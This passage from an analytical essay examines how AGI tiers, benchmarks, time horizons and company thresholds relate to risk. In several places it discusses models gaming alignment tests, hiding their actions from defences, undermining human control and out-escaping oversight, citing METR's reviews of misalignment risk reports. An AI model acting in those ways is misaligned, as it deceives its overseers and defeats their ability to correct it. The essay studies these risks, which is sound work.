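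The order in which a system gains its abilities also affects risk. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it learned a lot of chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning. A single overall level wouldn't show this imbalance.

Because risk also depends on how people use a system, they add a separate scale for autonomy:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | General AI likely to make it practical | Example risks |
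|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | People control the task and automate dull parts | None needed, since competent narrow AI is enough | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
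| 4: Expert | AI leads and people guide it or do parts of the work | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend.

On this view, capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, but people don't have to use it. A school could ban AI from an exam, and a hospital could use an extremely capable system only as a consultant. Two organisations with the same model can face different risks, so an evaluator needs to know the autonomy level as well as the tier.

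The table's pairings now look too neat. Morris and colleagues expected agents to become practical at about the Exceptional level. By late 2026, Anthropic was already running tens of thousands of agents with very little direct human checking, although the best models still failed many whole projects. The definition of the Agent level also assumes that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should, but a company can give a system that much freedom without first finding out whether it does.

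The "Four Phases of AGI", proposed in 2024, ties its levels to risk more directly. Below-human AGI, such as the chatbots of the time, brings bias, false information and help with fraud. Human-level AGI brings job losses, dependence on AI, and great power for whoever owns it. With moderately superhuman AGI, people might lose control but would still have a fighting chance. Superintelligent AGI is the phase in which AI would win a global power struggle against humanity.

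That top phase is defined by the outcome people fear, which makes it vivid but hard to use. Nobody can test for it safely, because the only conclusive test is an actual struggle between people and the AI. The outcome would also depend on how many robots the AI could control and how well people had secured their computers, so the same model could belong to different phases in different years. Even if evaluators could place a system in the top phase, they would know who would win a conflict but not how likely one was.

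Cotra claims in Planned Obsolescence that, after reaching supremacy in AI production, AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". Her claim has the same gap, though she makes it explicit with that condition.

### Why systems in the same tier can differ tenfold in risk

A simple formula separates the ability to do harm from the other things that risk depends on:

risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance it succeeds if nobody stops it × chance that defences fail to stop it

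The attempt could come from a person misusing the system or from the system itself. The table applies the formula to four imaginary systems over one year.

| System | Attempt | Success | Defences fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| B: as capable as A, but attempts are ten times rarer | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| C: much less capable than A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.002% |
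| D: more capable than A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2% |

A and B would be in the same tier, but A is ten times as risky. If a successful attempt would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year for A and 10 for B. A regulator with a risk threshold of 50 expected deaths a year would allow B and forbid A.

Higher capability mainly raises the chance of success, and its effect on risk depends on how likely the system already was to succeed. Going from C to A multiplies the risk by 500, but going from A to D only doubles it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Tiers are therefore most informative about risk when they separate systems that would almost certainly fail from those that might succeed. Above that point, most of the difference in risk comes from how often anyone tries and how good the defences are.

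Capability can affect these other numbers too. A system that is better at hiding what it does might raise the chance that defences fail from 0.2 to 0.8, which would quadruple the risk. A more useful tool may also attract more criminals. The formula still helps because an evaluator who uses it has to say which of the three numbers has changed and why.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similarly structured case for the safety of the company's models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly (ability), that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally (attempts), and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts (defences).

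OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that the three can move in different directions. Astra is much better at hacking than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more often in tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

Whether this makes up for the extra ability depends on how much ability increased. If Sol succeeded at some attack once in fifty attempts and Astra succeeded every time, the chance of success would have risen fiftyfold. The share of requests that got through fell fivefold, so the risk would be about ten times higher. Attackers can also try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made twenty would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

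The chance that a model itself makes a harmful attempt is harder to estimate. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and found it better at respecting security boundaries and staying within what it was permitted to do. That would reduce the number of attempts. However, Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that a model which scores well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. If all we know about system A is that the chance of an attempt is between 0.001 and 0.1, its risk is anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and more testing of its abilities would not narrow that range.

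### Dangerous abilities can arrive before any general tier

The main objection to using general tiers as warnings is that the warnings may come too late. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition". They name hacking, biological research and persuasion as areas where a system could be dangerous without having general intelligence.

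They also separate three stages: an AI with some capability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power between countries. Safety measures should start at the first stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it. Policies on jobs and education can wait for signs of the last stage. A government may reasonably use an AGI tier to decide when to retrain office workers, but the tier may be a poor guide to when to protect the electricity grid.

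A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the danger of waiting. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. In November, AISI ran a much harder test, with stronger security and no planted weaknesses, which it reported in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

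People can still reasonably dispute whether either Astra model is even a Competent AGI, since that depends on which tasks are on the list. A government that had decided to strengthen its computer security "when AGI arrives" could have spent December arguing about the definition, even though a model's ability to break into a fairly well-defended network doesn't depend on how well it would tutor or manage.

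However, this result measures ability rather than risk. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test shows that the chance of success in the formula has risen a lot under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how often people would try or how often safeguards and defenders would stop them.

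Two reviews by METR show how a risk assessment can consider more than ability. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

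A verdict of this kind holds only for a limited time. If the risk is low because the chance of success is low, as with system C in the table, the risk can rise several hundredfold as the models improve, even if nothing else gets worse. Measuring capability is most useful for judging risk in this situation, because it shows when the main reason for the low risk is disappearing. If safeguards were the main reason, evaluators would need to keep testing the safeguards instead.

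The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A further review two weeks later used much more private data and covered the risk of AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is too dangerous.

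### Whether any threshold brings sudden change

A more radical objection is that no level of capability deserves this much attention. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it affected the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no such obvious starting point or immediate effect. They argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses, policymakers and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently.

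One of their reasons is that new technology takes decades to spread. Companies have to develop products that use it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread this way. Meanwhile, people would move to tasks that AI hadn't yet automated, so even a system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI wouldn't cause sudden mass unemployment.

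Their other main reason is that capability differs from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is its ability to change the world around it. Writing difficult software is a capability, while being allowed to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions is a form of power that people decide whether to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those incentives where necessary. On this view, no level of capability would by itself make it impossible for people to stay in control.

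AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a longer paper in which Narayanan and Kapoor make the same case. The project agrees that there will be no single moment of change, but argues that gradual change can still be fast, just as Mount Everest has a continuous slope but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

The project argues that the most eager users set the pace of AI's spread, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful ones. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Yet in one study the project cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The project also thinks AI's effects would be enormous even if only AI companies, governments and armed forces adopted it quickly.

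Events since then have partly supported each side. The wider economic effects of AI were still muted in early 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. But inside Anthropic, Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading about a quarter of it within six months, which is extremely fast for any technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might eventually improve itself without limit, and they want early-warning systems for that. They argue that an AGI label wouldn't serve as a warning, because a system could qualify as AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse. That is a good argument for measuring AI research ability directly.

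The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for labour displacement, which requires thousands of employers to change how they work. It is much weaker for misuse, because one criminal with access to a capable model may be enough to break into a company's network.

Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree most deeply about oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people choosing to keep AI as a tool, backed by monitoring and audits. The AI Futures Project thinks these controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, partly because they gain time, but doesn't expect them to work on systems far beyond it. It compares the change to the difference between ordinary computer security and defending against a foreign intelligence service. A good password stops most thieves, but a spy agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

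If a system became so capable that its attempts always succeeded and no defence could stop it, both of those probabilities in the formula would be 1, and the risk would equal the chance of an attempt. For system A, that would be 10% a year instead of 1%. The risk could then be reduced only by making the system less likely to try, and evaluators currently know less about the chance of an attempt than about the other probabilities.

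## Tying tiers to technical milestones, and what fails without them

A technical milestone is a specific test result or measurement that shows a system has reached a tier. Without one, a tier is only a description, and people who accept the same description can disagree by decades about when a system will fit it, or about whether one already does.

### How wording changes a forecast

Wording can shift longer-range forecasts by even more than the doubling or tripling that Cotra describes. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. They asked other respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) cites both dates to argue that more evidence about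 AI's abilities won't by itself settle disputes about AGI.

The median date for machines that can do every task is 2047, 24 years after 2023, and the median for every occupation is 2116, 93 years after. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of judges and nurses, while "every task" made them think of tests. Someone who quotes only one of these medians can make the same profession seem to expect such machines either fairly soon or much later.

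A milestone reduces this problem because everyone forecasts the same event. Two people may still differ by decades on when an AI will first complete 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but they are then disagreeing about the technology.

### Whether AGI is already here

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, then declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, adds that no test for AGI is generally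 accepted.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge from inside. In the early 2000s, every AI system was so narrow that "AGI" was clear enough as a name for something different. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so some serious people can say that AGI arrived in 2025 while others say it is at least a decade away.

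The dispute at the start of 2026 over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI shows how little an argument about the word can settle. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that it basically was. Cotra replied that it couldn't do some useful cognitive jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at "most" valuable work, so one failure doesn't refute the claim, and neither side had a list of jobs to check the model against. Cotra found the argument uninteresting and moved on to defining a self-sufficient AI population.

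Toner similarly recommends that anyone who says everything will change after AGI name the ability that would cause the change. For example, a sudden acceleration in AI progress might come from fully automated AI research, and permanent mass unemployment might come from AI that adapts to new work as well as people do.

She thinks "superintelligence" is still usable because it is further away, though it may not stay usable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step up. Rival companies could keep such an agreement only if they could all recognise when one of them had taken a step.

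### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

| Date | What AGI would change | Who or what would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI, according to later reports |
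| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology | Whether OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, and its rights to research methods would end by 2030 at the latest | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
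| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

The $100 billion test reportedly required systems to have "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI might have met it before earning any of the money. Someone would then have had to judge a sales forecast instead of checking actual profits, when OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

Under the clause, a neutral expert panel would apply the contractual definition, but the companies hadn't published that definition, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would count. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged, but they replaced the terms two months later.

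Under the new arrangement, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't give the companies' reasons for the change or specify whether the panel still has a role. Brockman has since confirmed to reporters that AGI no longer has a contractual trigger and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

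He said this at the launch of Astra, a little over four months after the terms changed. His opinion had no effect on the contract under the new terms, whereas under the October 2025 terms a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake.

### Superintelligence in proposed laws

A person facing prison can't renegotiate a bad definition the way a company can with its partner. Two proposals in the United States Congress define superintelligence and attach very different consequences to it.

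The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines a tier of AI by three characteristics. The AI must let a device or program work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have all three.

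The second characteristic is close to what most people call AGI, and the bill doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. The word "potentially" makes the third hard to rule out for any capable programming model. But these weaknesses have little effect, because the bill's duties apply to a different group of systems, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to join a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence mainly determines what the programme investigates and reports to Congress.

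Regulators can count operations, at least roughly, but the count measures how much computation a developer used rather than what the system can do. A developer with better training methods could build a more capable system while staying below the threshold. The bill allows for this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, which would take effect only after Congress approved it.

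*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban any system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Read literally, this definition would cover systems that millions of people already use, since they translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most people can. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, use "superintelligence" for systems that outperform tens of thousands of experts.

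The proposal's other test is whether a system can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can safely carry out that test in full. These definitions come from a summary, and the bill may be more precise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the full text wasn't public when the sponsors announced the bill.

### A tier that nobody notices

A well-worded tier can still fail if nobody checks whether AI has reached it. Cotra expects this to happen with adequacy in AI research. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether a self-sufficient AI population exists. AI would do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, but it would be unclear whether the few people still involved could be replaced.

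Developers have little reason to pay for a test that might only bring them new duties. A milestone therefore needs a date and someone responsible for running the test, as well as a score.

### Benchmark scores as milestones

Scores on public tests are the easiest milestones to attach to a tier, but they can go out of date within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

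ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for AI for an even shorter time. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

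Those two scores belong to the same model. The adapted set-up keeps Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, which seems fairer for measuring what Astra can do, since people don't forget their plan after every move. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike. Whether Astra met a tier that required "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore depend on the set-up, and the tier's author would need to choose one in advance.

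A high score on one benchmark can also be a poor guide to a model's other work. Astra's other scores, according to AGI Society, include 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A government that had tied AGI to FrontierMath would have declared it achieved by a model that failed more than half of AutomationBench. ARC Prize itself warns against treating a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

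Evaluators must also check which system achieved a result. OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the claims about Astra, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Evaluators who combine the achievements of several models could conclude that AGI exists when no single system qualifies.

Requiring several different tests partly solves this problem. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This keeps a system from qualifying because of one lucky strength. Someone still has to replace the tasks as they become easy, because a test can't show how far apart two models are once they score 98% and 100%.

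### METR's time horizons

A time horizon has no maximum score, so it stays useful for longer. To calculate one, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It plots how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

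At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. A tier that required a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would be 2.6 doublings away, so a model would reach it in roughly nine and a half months, around September 2027. Anyone could check this forecast, unlike "AGI within a few years".

The milestone has three weaknesses. Half of all attempts fail at the stated length, so a horizon of a month doesn't mean that anyone could hand over a month's work without checking it. The tasks are mostly software work, and their answers are easy to check. Success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as tasks got longer, so a horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

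The third weakness is that longer horizons are expensive to measure. Having three experts attempt each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours of work, or $1 million at $100 an hour, before any AI is tested. During that month, the models' horizons would grow by about another fifth. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding and optimisation, so human times on those tasks are becoming less useful for measuring the models' limits.

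### Measuring what happens without the staff

Cotra considers AI research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This definition does not refer to tasks.

In the earlier notation, this requires Y(0,A) to be more than 75% of Y(H,A). Planned Obsolescence describes such systems as somewhat better than parity. The hypothetical sector that had reached parity would still fail the 25% test, because removing its people cut output by a third.

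Cotra calls 25% a fairly arbitrary number, and the choice affects when a company crosses the threshold. If the loss from removing staff fell by ten percentage points a year, a company would pass a 50% threshold two and a half years before a 25% one. Publishing the estimated loss would be better than publishing only whether it is above or below the threshold.

No company will run the experiment, which is the larger problem. The result would also depend on the experiment's length, because AI agents might spend the first month completing projects that people had planned. And if scores on the "relevant benchmarks" were already near the maximum, progress would slow even if the staff stayed.

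The AI Futures Project's milestones share the first problem. Its "Automated Coder" and "Superhuman AI Researcher" both depend on which workers a company would rather lose, and no company has to make that choice. Its higher milestones are instead based on gaps in ability between people. In the forecasting model the project published at the end of 2025, an ASI must be ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

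This definition quantifies "far exceeds people", but the threshold depends on the scale. Suppose a typical professional scores 50 on a test and the best person scores 70. An ASI would have to score 110. If the test has a maximum of 100, no system can qualify, however capable. The definition therefore works only with scales that have no maximum, such as speed or ratings from direct contests.

### The companies' own thresholds for AI research

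OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written capability thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Threshold based on replacing or helping staff | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
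|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Packs two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates |

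The staffing thresholds describe very different amounts of automation. Giving everyone a good assistant makes a company more productive without replacing anybody. Automating an entry-level job removes the jobs where people start their careers, and automating any research team would almost remove the need for researchers.

The pace thresholds differ too. A company whose pace of progress had tripled would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the change was "substantial". This comparison is approximate because Anthropic measures progress by effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods, while OpenAI counts generations of models.

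Pace is easier to observe than the effect of hypothetical dismissals, but it is a late signal. If a company had to maintain five times its 2024 pace for three months before the threshold applied, it would by then have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI partly addresses this by adding an early signal, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though it would need to say how anyone could recognise one.

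A faster pace can also have causes other than AI automation. A company could, for example, reach a pace threshold by buying more chips. METR had to judge how much of Anthropic's faster progress was due to automation.

These differences make it risky for a law or treaty to refer simply to "the companies' thresholds". Companies also revise the documents that set these thresholds, so anyone who adopts one should cite the version it came from.

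### A scale with numeric gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to define tiers with numbers instead of words. The scale's format comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. It runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation that breaks when a web page changes) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

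A system gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten dimensions, including autonomy, planning, memory, coordination, physical ability and output per dollar. To reach a level, it must meet separate minimum scores, some of which are listed below.

| Dimension | AAI-2: self-improving | AAI-3: "baby AGI" | AAI-4: full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Range of tasks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
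| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Improving itself | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The scale also combines the ten scores with a geometric mean, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, a system that scored 0.9 on nine dimensions and 0.1 on the tenth would get 0.72 instead of 0.82.

Its most useful parts are two tests that Chojecki calls "closures". They show how a system works without help, which a one-off exam can't do. For maintenance closure, a system at AAI-2 must keep at least 80% of its original score for seven days while testers change the websites and software it depends on, with no human repairs. For expansion closure, a system must find and install a new tool and perform better with it. Testers then remove the tool to check that the improvement disappears.

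The numbers are less exact than they look, because evaluators convert each raw result to a score by choosing a low anchor that counts as 0 and a high anchor that counts as 1. Suppose a system gets 60 points on a planning test and the low anchor is 20. If the high anchor is 100, its score is 0.5 and it fails the AAI-3 requirement. If the high anchor is 70, its score is 0.8 and it passes. Chojecki suggests an expert team's result as one possible high anchor, but evaluators would again have to decide which experts to use.

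A more serious flaw in AAI-5 is that a longer exam can make a system count as "superhuman" even if it is no better. AAI-5 requires a system to beat expert groups on every type of task by a margin of, for example, two standard errors. A standard error measures how uncertain an average is, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a system beats the experts by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its lead is half a standard error on 25 tasks, so it fails, but two standard errors on 400 tasks, so it passes. The definition should also set a minimum size for the lead.

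Chojecki proves that an AAI-3 system will become superintelligent in a finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that each score keeps rising at no less than a fixed rate until it reaches the required level, and the proof doesn't establish whether any real system would keep improving like this. The scale is also untested, because Chojecki describes the benchmark it needs but doesn't build it or score any real system.

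### A framework for judging claims about AGI

Aguilera Briones takes the opposite approach and tests definitions instead of systems. The framework, published in June 2026, rates a definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

1. Can evaluators turn it into a test whose result they would agree on?
2. Does it require breadth, with the areas fixed in advance?
3. Does it say whether the system must act autonomously?
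4. Does it specify the people or standard to compare the system with?
5. Will results remain comparable after someone revises it?

There is no total score, so strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. A separate audit then records who wrote the definition, who would gain from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether anyone can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the definition.

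Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Popular claims about chatbots | Can pass, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
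| Replacing workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of ability | Morris and colleagues' levels | Fails, because the systems were only "Emerging" |
| A profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | Fails, because of weaknesses such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | The ARC-AGI tests | Fails, because the best competition entry scored 24% |

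Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to match a "well-educated adult" across the whole profile of abilities. The claim is based on the same standard, but only for the tasks on which AI does well. That choice is defensible only if it is made openly.

One of these verdicts relied on the 24% score on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize has since recorded 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the evidence no longer holds. This doesn't discredit the framework, which dates its verdicts because such results can change. Any claim that a system is or isn't AGI needs a date for the same reason.

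Only Aguilera Briones has used the framework, choosing the definitions, rating them and judging the results, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. The framework also assumes that the goal is a fair public verdict. Aguilera Briones notes that someone who wants an early warning would reasonably accept more false alarms.

A usable tier must specify both what to measure, where Chojecki's scale is strongest, and who should be trusted to measure it, which is this framework's main strength.

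### A worked tier entry

The example entry below is for a tier that matters a great deal to forecasts but has no agreed test. It uses Cotra's 25% measure, Chojecki's idea of leaving a system to run without repairs, and Aguilera Briones's questions about judges and revisions. The name deliberately omits "AGI".

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier | Nearly unstaffed AI research |
| In words | If an AI company's research staff stopped work for a year, its AI systems would keep its research going at more than 75% of the usual pace. |
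| Indicator 1: removal trial | The company randomly assigns 40 month-long projects to run with or without staff, on equal budgets. Outside graders, who don't know which is which, value the unstaffed projects at more than 75% of the staffed ones. |
| Indicator 2: outside questions | The system answers ten unpublished research questions that human teams have also answered. Reviewers who don't know the authors rate at least five of its papers as good as the human team's or better. |
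| Indicator 3: long run | The system runs a small, isolated research programme for 90 days with no human repairs. Its progress is more than 75% of that of a matching programme with staff. |
| Judges | Three evaluators whom neither the developer nor its competitors pay. Each writes a verdict before seeing the others', and they publish their reasons. |
| Reached | The system passes all three indicators. |
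| In doubt | The system passes exactly two, the judges disagree, or nobody has run all three tests on the developer's best model in the past six months. |
| Revision | Every six months, or sooner if test material leaks or a test becomes too easy. Changes apply only to later tests, and old results stay public with their version number. |

The indicators use different work, graders and lengths of time, so they are less likely to all be wrong at once. The removal trial uses a company's real projects, but the company could choose easy ones. For the papers, outsiders choose the research questions, but writing a paper is only part of research. The long run can reveal errors that build up over months, but a small programme may be easier to manage than a large one.

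Some invented error rates show why the entry treats "reached" and "in doubt" differently. Suppose each indicator wrongly passes an unqualified system 10% of the time and wrongly fails a qualified one 20% of the time, and that these errors are independent. An unqualified system would pass all three indicators only 0.1% of the time, so a false verdict of "reached" would be rare. A qualified system would pass all three only 51% of the time, but it would pass at least two about 90% of the time.

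A regulator could therefore apply the safety measures as soon as a system might have reached the tier, while a company could advertise the tier only after its system has reached it. The isolated programme also needs a way to stop the system at any time.

Six months is a short time between revisions of a legal standard. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months, and a test that was hard at one revision could be easy by the next.

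In late 2026, this entry would place every leading developer in doubt, because none has published all three tests on its best model. That would probably be a false alarm, given METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the AI-written research papers that human reviewers rejected. The rule is still useful because a developer could end the doubt only by running the tests, which would make it much harder for AI to pass the tier unnoticed.
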